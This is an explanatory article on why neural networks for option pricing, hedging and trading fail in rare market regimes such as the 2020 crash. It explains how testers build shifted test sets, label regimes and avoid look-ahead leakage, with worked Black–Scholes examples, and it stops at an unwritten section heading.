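# Neural networks in rare market conditions: why they fail and how to test them with shifted test sets

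## What a market regime is and why an ordinary test set can miss the rare ones

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs come close to the known answers in a large set of examples. Banks, funds and researchers use neural networks to price and hedge options, forecast returns and trade. Most trading days are ordinary, so most of the examples are too, and a network that is accurate on those days can still make its largest errors in a crash. Testers usually set aside part of the data at random and measure the network's error on it. This reveals little about the network's errors in a crash, because the set-aside data is as ordinary as the rest. Testers therefore also build test sets that deliberately differ from the training data.

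### What the networks do

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a price fixed in advance, called the strike. A call is an option to buy, so a call with a strike of 100 pays 20 if the stock ends at 120 and nothing if it ends at 90. Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns over a year. A stock with a volatility of 0.2 commonly moves up or down by about 20% in a year. Options cost more when volatility is high because a call holder, for example, gains from large rises and loses nothing extra from large falls.

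A pricing network takes the terms of a contract and the state of the market as input and outputs a price. Training reduces the network's loss, which is typically the average squared difference between its prices and reference prices. The reference prices often come from a slow calculation, and the network's advantage is speed. *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* (2026) reports a network that prices options about 5,000 times as fast as Monte Carlo simulation, which averages the payoff over many random price paths. The input can include a whole volatility surface, which gives the volatility that market prices imply at each strike and expiry. The network in *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2025) uses these surfaces to price options that have no exact formula.

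A bank that has sold a call option loses money when the stock rises, so it holds some shares to offset the loss. A hedging network takes the stock price, the time until the option expires and the bank's current holding as input, and outputs the number of shares to hold until the next adjustment. There are usually no correct holdings for the network to learn from, so training runs it along many price paths and scores the final profit or loss, for example by its variance or by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

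A forecasting network takes recent prices and other data and outputs an expected return, with the squared forecast error as its loss. A trading network outputs the position itself, and its loss may be the negative of the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns). The trading signal can be simple. *Quant Bust 2020* (Kakushadze, 2020) describes a rule that averages each stock's daily returns over the previous ten days, compares the result with the stock's industry, and bets that stocks that did better than their industry will fall back and those that did worse will catch up.

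### Regimes, test sets and shifts

A market regime is a stretch of market behaviour with roughly stable statistics, such as a calm or a crisis period. *KASPER* (2025), which forecasts stocks with regime-aware networks, lists volatility, the distribution of returns and risk factors as what changes between regimes. In the classic statistical model, the market is in a hidden state each day that sets the mean and variance of that day's return, and a table of probabilities governs the moves between states. Some versions have two states, calm and crisis, and others have four or more. Regimes can also be defined by monetary policy. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) looks for changes in such regimes in the US Treasury market. The way an analyst assigns days to regimes affects the results of any test that uses those labels.

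An episode is one unbroken spell of a regime, such as the crash of March 2020. The crisis share is the fraction of a dataset's observations that fall in the crisis regime. A rare regime makes up little or none of the training data, and researchers can't produce more real data from it on demand. *Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions* reports a debate at which David Jessop of UBS said of the market, "You have one sample," whereas a computer can play Go against itself as often as it likes.

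Consider a network with one small task: to price one-year calls on a stock that stands at 100, with interest at zero. Its inputs are the strike, between 80 and 120, and the volatility, between 0.1 and 0.3. The right answers come from the Black–Scholes formula, the standard formula for such options. With strike K and volatility σ, it gives the price

C = 100 · N(d₁) − K · N(d₂), where d₁ = ln(100/K)/σ + σ/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ.

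N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At a strike of 100, the call is worth 3.99 when volatility is 0.1, 7.97 when it is 0.2 and 11.92 when it is 0.3. In a crisis, volatility might reach 0.6, which would make the same call worth 23.58.

The support is the region of inputs that the training data covers, here the rectangle of strikes from 80 to 120 and volatilities from 0.1 to 0.3. A matched test set is unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, here new strikes and volatilities from those ranges. A shifted test set is unseen data that differs from the training data in a way the tester chose, such as calls at volatilities from 0.4 to 0.8. The support of real market data is rarely a simple rectangle. A day on which stocks and government bonds both fall sharply can lie outside it, even if the training data includes many days on which only one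 of them did.

Some developers state openly that they have assessed their network only within the region covered by its training data. *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025) does so for a network that values catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. For contracts outside that region, the paper recommends either simulating a wider region and retraining the network or returning to the slower valuation method that the network replaces.

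Two kinds of change can make a network fail. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or range, but the relation between the inputs and the correct answer stays the same. A jump in volatility from 0.2 to 0.6 is an example, since the Black–Scholes formula holds at both levels. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. Suppose the interest rate rises from zero to 5%. The call with a strike of 100 and a volatility of 0.2 is now worth 10.45 instead of 7.97. The network receives the same two inputs as before because the interest rate isn't one of them, so no choice of weights can make it price the call correctly at both rates.

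The trading rule that Kakushadze describes underwent a concept shift in March 2020. It depends on stocks in the same industry moving together, so that a gap between them tends to close. In the crash, investors sold huge amounts of index funds and futures without regard to which stocks normally move together. US shares lost roughly $12 trillion in value between February 19 and March 23, by Kakushadze's estimate, while funds classed as equity market neutral managed $76.2 billion at the end of 2019. The selling overwhelmed the usual pattern, and a gap no longer signalled a rebound.

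A rare condition is different from one outside the support of the training data. If 2% of the training volatilities in the call example lay between 0.3 and 0.8, high volatility would be rare but inside the support, and the network would have a few right answers to fit. If none did, it would have to extrapolate, with nothing in the data to correct it. A matched test set contains some crisis cases if crises are rare but inside the support, and a tester can pick them out. If crises are outside the support, it contains none, however large it is. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) makes this precise with two imaginary markets that produce identical data in calm times but behave differently in a crisis, so calm data alone cannot be used to determine which market it came from.

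A network's training data can cover some days of a crash thinly and others not at all. The VIX, an index of the volatility implied by US stock option prices, averaged 33 from the end of February 2020 to mid-November, 14 points above its average over the previous 30 years, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020). A reading of 33 corresponds to a volatility of 0.33, which is above the range in the call example. *Multi-Period Martingale Optimal Transport* (2026) trained a network for derivative pricing on VIX levels from 10 to 35, so 33 would fall just inside its range. With the VIX above 50, that network's error rose from 2.2% to 4.8%. The paper recommends switching to a classical solver once the VIX passes 35. The solver takes 4.7 seconds instead of about a twentieth of a second, but its error is 0.01%.

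Neural networks do not always fail in a crisis. The commodity-option network in *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* stayed close to the reference prices on separate test data from the COVID and La Niña periods. But if its training set included other prices from those periods, the network had already seen those regimes, and the test does not show how it would perform in a new kind of crisis.

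### Why a random split gives little warning

The ordinary procedure shuffles the data, trains on most of it and tests on the remainder. Because the split is random, the test set has about the same crisis share as the training set. Write π for that share, L₀ for the average loss on calm days and L₁ for the average loss on crisis days. The loss over the whole test set is then

L = (1 − π) · L₀ + π · L₁.

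Suppose 2% of days are crisis days and the average error is 1 in both regimes, so that L = 1. If the error on crisis days rises fivefold, the overall average becomes 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. That is an increase of only 8%, which a tester could easily put down to chance. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so the average squared error would rise from 1 to 1.48, but the tester still couldn't tell from that single number that the increase comes from one regime.

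The small number of crisis days makes this worse. Ten years of data hold about 2,500 trading days, of which 50 would be crisis days. A test set of one fifth would contain around ten of them, perhaps all from one or two episodes. Shuffling also leaves neighbouring days of the same crash in the training set, so the ten test days closely resemble days used in training.

The network's average error can change when it is used in a period with a different mix of calm and crisis days. If 30% of the days in a later year are crisis days, the average error becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, about double the 1.08 on the test set, although the network has not changed. Poudel derives the general rule that the rise in loss equals the change in crisis share multiplied by the difference between crisis loss and calm loss. Here the rise is 0.28 × 4 = 1.12. There is no rise if the mix stays the same or if the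 network is equally accurate in both regimes. On 25 years of global stock indices, a penalty built on this idea tracked the actual gaps fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but only when Poudel used the crisis share that later occurred. Estimates from the training data alone were unreliable. Measuring the crisis loss separately is therefore safer than guessing how many crisis days lie ahead.

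Two differences in loss separate overfitting from the effect of the shift. The overfitting gap is the loss on the matched test set minus the loss on the training set. It is large when the network has fitted quirks of its training examples. The shift gap is the loss on the shifted test set minus the loss on the matched test set. Suppose the call-pricing network is wrong by 0.02 on average in training, by 0.03 on the matched set and by 1.53 at volatilities from 0.4 to 0.8. The overfitting gap is 0.01 and the shift gap is 1.50. A smaller network or more examples from the same range might close the overfitting gap, but neither would add training examples at volatilities such as 0.6.

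Some shifted test sets are harder for any method. The attainable loss, which is the lowest loss a suitable reference method reaches on a test set, measures how hard that set is. In the call example, the attainable loss is zero on every test set because the formula is exact, so the whole gap comes from the network. For a forecast of returns in a crash, the attainable loss may be very high.

### What happened to models in 2020 and 2026

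Several quantitative funds ran into this problem during the pandemic in 2020. Renaissance Technologies, which ran the world's largest quantitative hedge fund, told clients that September that its funds "depend on models that are trained on historical data" and could be expected to behave abnormally in an abnormal year. Three of its funds lost between 20% and 27% through October, according to Bloomberg. The firm said the funds had hedged too little in the March collapse and then too much in the rebound, because the models overcompensated for the first mistake. Coatue, an investment firm, pulled its $350 million quantitative fund out of the market in early April after finding its algorithm unreliable, according to The Next Web's *This $350M 'quant fund' played the stock market using real-time data* (2020). Michael Heldmann, who manages equity funds, said in *Model misfires raise questions over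 training data* that models built on long histories failed "pretty spectacularly" that year.

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes an August 2020 survey in which around 35% of banks also reported that the pandemic had hurt their machine learning models. The 26 banks surveyed held about 88% of UK bank assets. But the survey covered every kind of machine learning, including systems that look for money laundering, and it did not measure how large the damage was.

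Markets became volatile again in autumn 2026 as investors sold shares of AI companies. Systematic funds, which trade by computer model, lost 3.6% in October, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. In China, all six groups of long-only quantitative strategies in Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) fell by more than 10% and trailed their benchmark indices. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 10% in the week to November 20, its worst week since March 2020. As of late October, though, systematic long/short funds were still up 18.7% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off*.

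Such losses are weak evidence that neural networks failed. The accounts are mostly about quantitative models in general, many of which may contain no network, and a fund's return also depends on its borrowing, its hedges and what other funds are doing. Funds run by human stock-pickers lost 3.5% in October 2026, almost exactly what the systematic funds lost, which suggests a common cause. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes the losses to managers cutting risk, a reversal in momentum trades and the unwinding of crowded positions (trades that many funds hold at once). When one fund has to sell, prices move against all the others, however good their forecasts were. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that a forced sale by a single large fund or trading desk set off that month's sudden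 losses.

Results also varied too much for one explanation. D.E. Shaw's main fund gained about 15% in the first ten months of 2020. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) noted that the fund also rose 0.7% in October 2026. The widest split was within Renaissance, where the Medallion fund, open only to current and former partners, gained 76% in 2020 while two funds for outside investors lost about 23% and 34%, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020* (2021). An investor in Medallion said the funds ran on the same software. Medallion held its positions for a much shorter time and could adapt as the market turned.

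## Why a network trained on common conditions goes wrong on rare ones

A fund can lose money in a crisis because of its borrowing, its competitors, or errors by its network. These errors have four main causes. Training may have given rare cases too little weight, the network may have to extrapolate, the inputs may omit a variable that marks the regime, or the relation between the inputs and the answer may have changed. More crisis data helps with some of these causes but does little for others, so a tester needs to identify the cause of an error.

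### Little weight on rare cases

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, so a regime influences the weights roughly in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose that 2% of the training volatilities in the call example lie above 0.3. A change to the weights lowers the average loss only if

0.02 · (fall in crisis loss) > 0.98 · (rise in calm loss).

The crisis loss must therefore fall by more than 49 times as much as the calm loss rises. A network too small to fit both regions well will fit the calm one. A large network can often fit both, so it faces little trade-off.

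Even a large network needs enough crisis examples. A neural network is made of many small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function called the activation. One common activation, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces, and training has to put the kinks in the right places. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve y = x² with ReLU networks of fixed size. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 improved the placement of the kinks and reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12.

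A straight piece of width h that joins two points on a curve f misses the curve by at most

h² · max|f″| / 8,

where f″ is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply the curve bends. For a call with a strike of 130, the second derivative of the price with respect to volatility is about 76 at a volatility of 0.3 and falls from there. If the only examples are at 0.3 and 0.6, the formula allows an error of up to 0.85 between them, and the actual error halfway is 0.30. With an example every 0.03, the limit drops below 0.01.

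The choice of loss also affects how much weight rare conditions get in training. Some hedging networks minimise the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. If 2% of the training paths are crisis paths and all of them fall in that 5%, they make up two fifths of the outcomes being averaged.

To check for this cause, a tester can split the training loss by regime. If the network is inaccurate even on the crisis examples in the training set, the average loss has hidden that error. The tester can then retrain with more crisis examples or give the existing ones more weight. If low weight was the cause, the error on crisis examples falls sharply and the error on calm examples barely changes.

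### Extrapolation in a straight line

If the training data has no volatilities above 0.3, it has no crisis examples to reweight. The network still outputs a price at a volatility of 0.6, but that price depends on how the network's structure extrapolates from the training range.

Researchers reported as early as 1992 that neural networks extrapolate simple polynomials badly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found a general pattern for ReLU networks. Their theorem concerns a network f with two layers and squared loss. Start at the origin, where every input is zero, move a distance t in some direction v, and then take a further step of length h in the same direction. As t grows,

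f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β · h,

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. In other words, the output becomes a straight line along every direction from the origin. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε, so halving the remaining deviation takes about twice the distance.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues found that the outputs became linear almost immediately outside the training data. Straight lines fitted to those outputs always accounted for more than 99% of the variation (R² > 0.99). The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

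In the call example, developers would normally rescale the inputs so that the origin lies in the middle of the training data. Raising the volatility at a strike near the middle of its range then moves the input straight away from the origin. The training volatilities have their middle at 0.2 and their upper edge at 0.3, so a volatility of 0.6 is four times as far from the middle as the edge is.

To see what a straight line does to the price, let the training strikes run from 80 to 130, and assume the best case, in which the network matches both the price and the slope of the Black–Scholes formula at a volatility of 0.3. For an at-the-money call, whose strike equals the stock price of 100, the price there is 11.92 and the slope is 39.45 per unit of volatility. The network's price at 0.6 is then

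11.92 + 0.3 · 39.45 ≈ 23.8,

which is very close to the true price of 23.6. Other strikes do worse.

| Strike | True price at volatility 0.3 | Straight-line price at 0.6 | True price at 0.6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 23.53 | 31.56 | 32.62 | −1.06 |
| 100 | 11.92 | 23.76 | 23.58 | +0.18 |
| 120 | 5.44 | 16.22 | 17.09 | −0.87 |
| 130 | 3.57 | 12.78 | 14.58 | −1.80 |

At the money, the true slope hardly changes between the two volatilities, so a straight line works well. At a strike of 130, the slope rises from about 31 to 40, and the line falls 12% short. The error from the same shift therefore depends on the strike, and a tester who tried only at-the-money calls would wrongly conclude that the network extrapolates well.

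Real networks may not match the slope at the edge of the training range. If the at-the-money slope there were 10% too low, the predicted price at a volatility of 0.6 would be 22.6, about 1.0 below the true price. The tester might not notice this error within the training range, because over the last 0.02 of volatility the error changes the price by less than 0.08.

At extreme volatilities the straight line gives impossible prices. A call can't be worth more than the stock, but the at-the-money line passes the stock price of 100 at a volatility of about 2.5. *Setting boundaries for neural networks* describes a remedy that Vladimir Piterbarg of NatWest Markets helped to develop. The remedy is to work out how the pricing function behaves at very large inputs and build that behaviour into the approximation. The call's price, for example, approaches the stock price as volatility grows.

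A developer can also give the network a transformed input. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained a small ReLU network on y = x² for x between 0 and 1. Its predictions beyond 1 continued in a straight line, but a second network that received both x and x² predicted much more accurately for x up to 2. They knew the right transformation in advance, which a developer usually doesn't.

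Straight-line extrapolation can be correct when the true relation is linear, but only if the training data varies in enough ways. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks learn a linear function everywhere if the data extends from the origin in every direction. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the networks extrapolated linear functions incorrectly. Market data often has gaps of this kind, such as too few days on which stocks and bonds both fell sharply.

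*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory. It compares examples by how the network's output on each one responds to small changes in the weights, and predicts that the network will fail when a new input produces a kind of response that the training data did not. Here too, one shift had uneven effects, as a network trained on handwritten digits was relatively accurate on seven of the ten printed digits but poor on 6, 7 and 9.

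### Other activations and the drift towards a constant

The older activations tanh and sigmoid level off for large inputs, and so do networks built from them. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks on predicting how soil slowly settles under a load. All three fit the first two years of data with typical errors of 2 to 3 mm, then predicted the settlement up to year ten. The ReLU prediction kept growing in a straight line, while the tanh and sigmoid predictions flattened too early.

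Many transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use a smoother activation called GELU. A single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, but a network of them can grow in both directions. Rocha and colleagues tested this by training networks on y = x² between −3 and 3. Of 15 GELU networks, 14 kept growing in both directions, because fitting the curve had produced some units that are nearly linear to the left and others that are nearly linear to the right. At x = 200, one GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Close to the training range, the GELU network was more accurate than the ReLU and sigmoid networks, so testing it only slightly beyond the data would not have revealed how badly it failed further out.

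Deep networks with many inputs often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a single constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction that ignores the input altogether, which is the number c that minimises

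(1/N) · Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to yN are the training answers and L is the loss. With squared loss, c is simply the average training answer.

Kang and colleagues traced this drift to the network's later layers. The weights there respond mainly to patterns that occur in the training data, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which fades further from layer to layer. The biases do not depend on the input, so they increasingly determine the output as the signal fades. In the trained networks, the biases together produced an output close to the best constant prediction. The drift appeared with several architectures and loss functions, but exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

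For the call, falling back to a constant would be much worse than continuing in a straight line. If strikes run from 80 to 130 and all combinations of strike and volatility are equally common, the average price over the training range is about 7.8. At a volatility of 0.6, that is 15.8 too low at the money and 6.8 too low at a strike of 130. Rocha and colleagues point out that a constant can also be more dangerous because it looks plausible. A price of 7.8 would not stand out as an error, whereas a call price above the stock price would.

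The same drift may do little harm in a forecasting network, because the average daily return is close to zero and a forecast near zero may be about as good as any other during a crash. But a hedging network that fell back to its average holding could leave a bank badly exposed, since the number of shares needed for the hedge changes quickly when the stock moves a lot.

A network's design mostly determines whether its output continues in a straight line or drifts to a constant. According to Rocha and colleagues, unlimited growth is typical of networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. A ReLU version of the two-input call network has all three features. The drift is more likely with many inputs, with normalisation, or with an output that can't leave a fixed range, such as a probability. A network that takes a whole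 volatility surface as input could therefore behave more like an image network than the small call network does. But Kang and colleagues did not test market data, and they say they can't yet predict exactly when the drift occurs. A tester can find out which happens by feeding the network increasingly extreme inputs and plotting the outputs.

*When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) extends the constant-prediction finding to tabular foundation models, which read a table of examples together with a new case and predict the answer for that case. Such a model gives each example a weight that depends on the new case. The paper proves that if a case is so unfamiliar that all the examples receive nearly equal weight, the prediction approaches the same constant for every such case. The model is then no more accurate on these cases than a fixed guess.

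A network's predictions aren't always worse outside its training range. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight Space Sequence Modelling*, trained a standard network on part of a cosine curve, and its mean squared error rose from 0.0002 inside the training range to 2.37 outside it. On readings from air-quality sensors, though, the error fell from 0.32 inside to 0.23 outside. The readings outside the range may have been easier to predict.

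New architectures have so far had mixed results. Nzoyem divided the training range into successive zones, learned how the best-fitting line changed from one zone to the next, and continued that pattern beyond the range. This cut the error outside the range from 2.37 to 0.35 on the cosine curve. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined small networks of different depths. This reduced the extrapolation error on a sine curve from 1.17 to 0.08 but quadrupled it on a tanh curve, where the ordinary network had done very well. On electricity data, the combined network reduced the error by about a quarter over the shortest extrapolation window but by only 1% over the longest.

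The clearest sign of extrapolation is an error that is small up to the edge of the training range and grows beyond it. Training on examples from the new region should then remove most of the error. Disagreement among networks is a less reliable sign. Pastore and Carnini trained 100 networks on random resamples of the same data and drew a band around the middle 68% of their predictions. The band widened quickly beyond x = 1, but from about x = 1.25 the true curve lay outside it. Rocha and colleagues also found that groups of networks could be confidently wrong far from their training data.

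### A missing variable

A network can fail even when its inputs look completely ordinary. Suppose the call network receives only the strike, and volatility is 0.2 on calm days and 0.6 on crisis days. With squared loss and 2% crisis days, the best possible output for the at-the-money call is the average

0.98 · 7.97 + 0.02 · 23.58 = 8.28.

This price is 0.31 too high on calm days and 15.30 too low on crisis days. If the tester retrains the network with equal numbers of both, the output rises to about 15.8, which is wrong by about 7.8 in either regime. Giving crisis days more weight lowers the crisis error only by raising the calm error. A larger network would do no better, because it would receive the same input in both regimes and could return only one price.

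In *On the Limitations of Neural Networks for Option Pricing*, Raheja and Pochhi (2025) trained networks at a volatility of 0.2, tested them at 0.3 and found significant errors. They attribute the errors to "fundamental representational limits of current architectures" rather than to problems in training. Whether they are right depends on whether volatility was an input to the networks, which the abstract does not specify.

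If volatility was not an input, the networks could not detect the change. A network that had learned the at-the-money price perfectly would still return 7.97 when the correct price was 11.92, whatever its architecture. The Black–Scholes formula would give the same wrong price if a trader left its volatility at 0.2.

If volatility were instead an input but equalled 0.2 in every training example, each unit in the first layer would multiply it by some weight w and add the same amount, w · 0.2, to its sum every time. That amount would act just like the bias, so many combinations of w and bias would fit the data equally well but give different prices at a volatility of 0.3. This problem comes from the data, and it is the same one Xu and colleagues found when they held one input constant.

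If the training volatilities varied a little around 0.2, the network could have learned how the price changes with volatility there. Extending that slope in a straight line to a volatility of 0.3 gives an at-the-money price of 11.94, compared with the true price of 11.92. At a strike of 120, the straight line gives a price about 0.42 too low. Some of the error would then come from the network's structure, but the effect would be small for many contracts.

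There is also direct evidence that ordinary networks can represent the pricing function over a much wider range. The network in *Pricing options and computing implied volatilities using neural networks* (2019) took volatility as an input and was trained on a million simulated examples, with volatilities from 0.01 to 1. Its typical error on new calls was about 0.009% of the strike. Raheja and Pochhi are probably right that longer training would not have removed the errors they saw. But the stronger claim that the architecture caused those errors holds only if volatility was an input and varied enough in training for the network to learn its effect. Rocha and colleagues make the narrower and better-supported argument that a network whose output is made of straight pieces can't continue a curve correctly forever.

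Developers can give the network a variable that marks the regime. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) gives a pricing network volatility estimates from GARCH, a standard statistical model that estimates current volatility from past returns. These estimates lag at the start of a crash because most of the returns used to compute them come from the calm period before it. A volatility surface taken from current option prices reacts faster. The network in *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces* priced American puts, which the holder can exercise at any time before expiry, close to the reference values on surfaces that were not in its training data. But those surfaces also came from market history. The network would still have to extrapolate from a surface unlike any in the past, even though it had the right input.

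A missing variable shows up as nearly identical inputs with very different correct answers. The network's errors also tend to go in the same direction throughout a regime. For example, it might price every option too low during a crisis. A tester can plot the errors against variables that the network did not receive, such as volatility, interest rates or trading volume. If one of these explains the pattern, the tester can add that variable and retrain the network on data in which it varies.

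### A changed relation

A missing variable and a changed relation affect a network in the same way, because in both cases the correct answer for the same input changes. The practical question is whether anyone could have supplied a variable that distinguishes the old case from the new one. This is possible when interest rates rise, because rates are public. It was much harder in the forced selling of March 2020, which Kakushadze described, because nobody outside the funds knew exactly how much they still had to sell.

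For example, suppose that in the training data a stock that falls 1% behind its industry recovers 0.2% the next day on average. During a wave of forced selling, the stock falls 1% behind again, but the next day it loses another 0.5%. The network still predicts a gain of 0.2%, so its forecast is off by 0.7 percentage points and has the wrong sign. A gap of 1% is common, so a system that flags unusual inputs would not flag this one.

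Option prices can change in the same way. They depend on the risk-neutral distribution, which is the distribution of future returns that the market has priced in. If traders start to fear a crash more, options that pay off in a crash become more expensive, even if the network's inputs stay the same. *A market resilient data-driven approach to option pricing* (2024) tries to make networks robust to such changes by translating two different return distributions into a common form. It reports more accurate prices under large shifts, using options on two Indian stock indices, the NIFTY 50 and the NIFTY Bank. The translation uses a fixed set of parameters, so it may not cover changes those parameters can't represent.

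Networks can still perform some tasks when prices move differently than they did in training. *Detecting asset price bubbles using deep learning* (2022) trained a network on simulated markets in which volatility depends only on the asset's price and the date, and tested it on markets in which volatility also moves randomly. The network still detected bubbles, probably because the features that distinguish a bubble are similar enough in both kinds of market.

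To check whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, a tester can train a second network on crisis data alone and compare it with the original on inputs that are common in both regimes. If the second network is more accurate in the crisis and their predictions differ on those inputs, the relation has probably changed. Another sign is that adding calm data to the second network's training makes its crisis predictions worse. If the two networks' predictions match on familiar inputs and the original fails only on extreme ones, extrapolation is the more likely explanation.

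It is difficult to check a network in rare regimes because there is so little data. A network trained on 50 crisis days from one or two episodes may learn what was peculiar to those episodes. Errors can also grow when nothing is wrong with the network. If the random part of daily returns becomes three times as large, even a perfect forecast of the average return will have errors three times as large, and its squared error will rise ninefold.

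## Building shifted test sets from market history

Past crashes are the only real crisis data a tester has, so building a shifted test set from history means choosing which crashes to keep out of training. The tester states the claim being tested, labels the regimes, holds out whole episodes, removes training examples that overlap with the held-out ones, and keeps a matched test set as a control.

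### Stating the claim

The right way to split the data depends on how someone will use the network. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same transaction records. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, and Bob wants to stop fraud in new ones. Alice can test on a random sample, because the transactions she will check come from the same pool as her training data. Bob has to test on transactions that came after his training data, because a random split would make his model look better than it is.

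A bank that fills gaps in old option price records is in Alice's position, while a bank that will price options next year is in Bob's. The second bank might make the precise claim that, in a crash absent from its training data, a network trained on data up to the end of 2019 can forecast the volatility of US stocks over the next 20 trading days at least as accurately as a GARCH model. From this claim, the tester knows when training ends, what the test set must contain and which reference method to use. To test a claim about a crash worse than any in training, the tester would have to hold out the worst crash on record.

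### Labelling the regimes

The simplest way to label crisis days is with a volatility threshold, such as an annualised volatility above 0.3 over the last 20 daily returns. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it reacts slowly. If daily moves suddenly grow from about 1% to 4%, the 20-day figure passes 0.3 on the fourth day of the crisis. When the moves shrink back to 1%, it stays above 0.3 until the seventeenth calm day. A threshold on the VIX reacts faster because the VIX is calculated from current option prices.

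A threshold can also split one crash into several crisis spells if volatility briefly dips below it. Some spells might then fall in the training set and others in the test set. A tester can prevent this by merging spells that are only a few weeks apart and holding out the whole merged episode.

Defining a test set by fixed dates, such as February 19 to March 23, 2020, keeps all the days of a crash together. But choosing the dates requires hindsight, since nobody knew on February 19 that the market had peaked. The end date is also a matter of judgement. A test set that stops on March 23 leaves out the rebound, when Renaissance's funds hedged too much.

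A hidden Markov model, the classic model with hidden market states, estimates the probability that each day belongs to a crisis. The simplest version has two states, calm and crisis. Suppose returns average zero in both states, with a standard deviation of 0.8% on calm days and 3% on crisis days. A calm day has a 0.1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis day has a 5% chance of being followed by a calm one. Crises then last 1/0.05 = 20 days on average and make up 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, of days in the long run.

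Nobody observes the state directly, so the model updates a probability each day. If yesterday's crisis probability was p, the probability before today's return arrives is

q = 0.95 · p + 0.001 · (1 − p).

After a return r, it becomes

q · f₁(r) / [q · f₁(r) + (1 − q) · f₀(r)],

where f₀ and f₁ are the normal densities of returns in the calm and crisis states. Suppose p is 1% and the market falls by 2%. A fall of that size is about five times as likely in a crisis, which raises the probability to only 5%. If the market falls another 3% the next day, which is about 183 times as likely in a crisis, the probability jumps to 90%.

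The model therefore accounts for both the size of the moves and how long they last. However, the analyst must choose the number of states, and the state with the larger standard deviation may include violent rallies that few people would call a crisis.

### How labels leak the future

Analysts often estimate a hidden Markov model from the whole history, then calculate the crisis probability for each day from the returns before and after it, which is called smoothing. In the example, the crisis probability for the day of the 2% fall rises from 5% to 88% when the next day's 3% fall is included. A network that received the smoothed probability as an input would seem to predict the 3% fall, but the input was calculated using that fall.

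Thresholds can also leak future information. If a tester defines a crisis as the most volatile 5% of days between 1990 and 2020, the cut-off depends on the crashes of 2008 and 2020, so nobody could have calculated it in 2005. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that splitting the data correctly afterwards can't remove information that an earlier fitted step has already used.

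The tester can avoid this problem by estimating the threshold or the model's parameters from the training data alone and then keeping them fixed. The tester updates the crisis probability each day using only the returns up to that day. This method, called filtering, gives a crisis probability of 5% on the day of the first fall.

Hindsight does less harm when the tester uses it only to choose which past days to test on, because the network never receives the label. But choosing days by the outcome the network has to predict can still distort the result. Suppose daily returns are unpredictable and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The best forecast is always zero. If the tester keeps only the days when the market fell by more than 2%, the average return on those days is −2.37%, so even the best forecast looks far too optimistic.

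*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) runs a test of this kind on networks that predict the direction of the next day's price. The test keeps only the cases in which the price then moved by at least a minimum amount. The paper calls the result an offline benchmark because no trader could pick those cases in advance. A tester can avoid this problem by holding out whole episodes, including their rebounds, or by choosing days using something known beforehand, such as the previous evening's VIX.

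### Removing overlap at the boundaries

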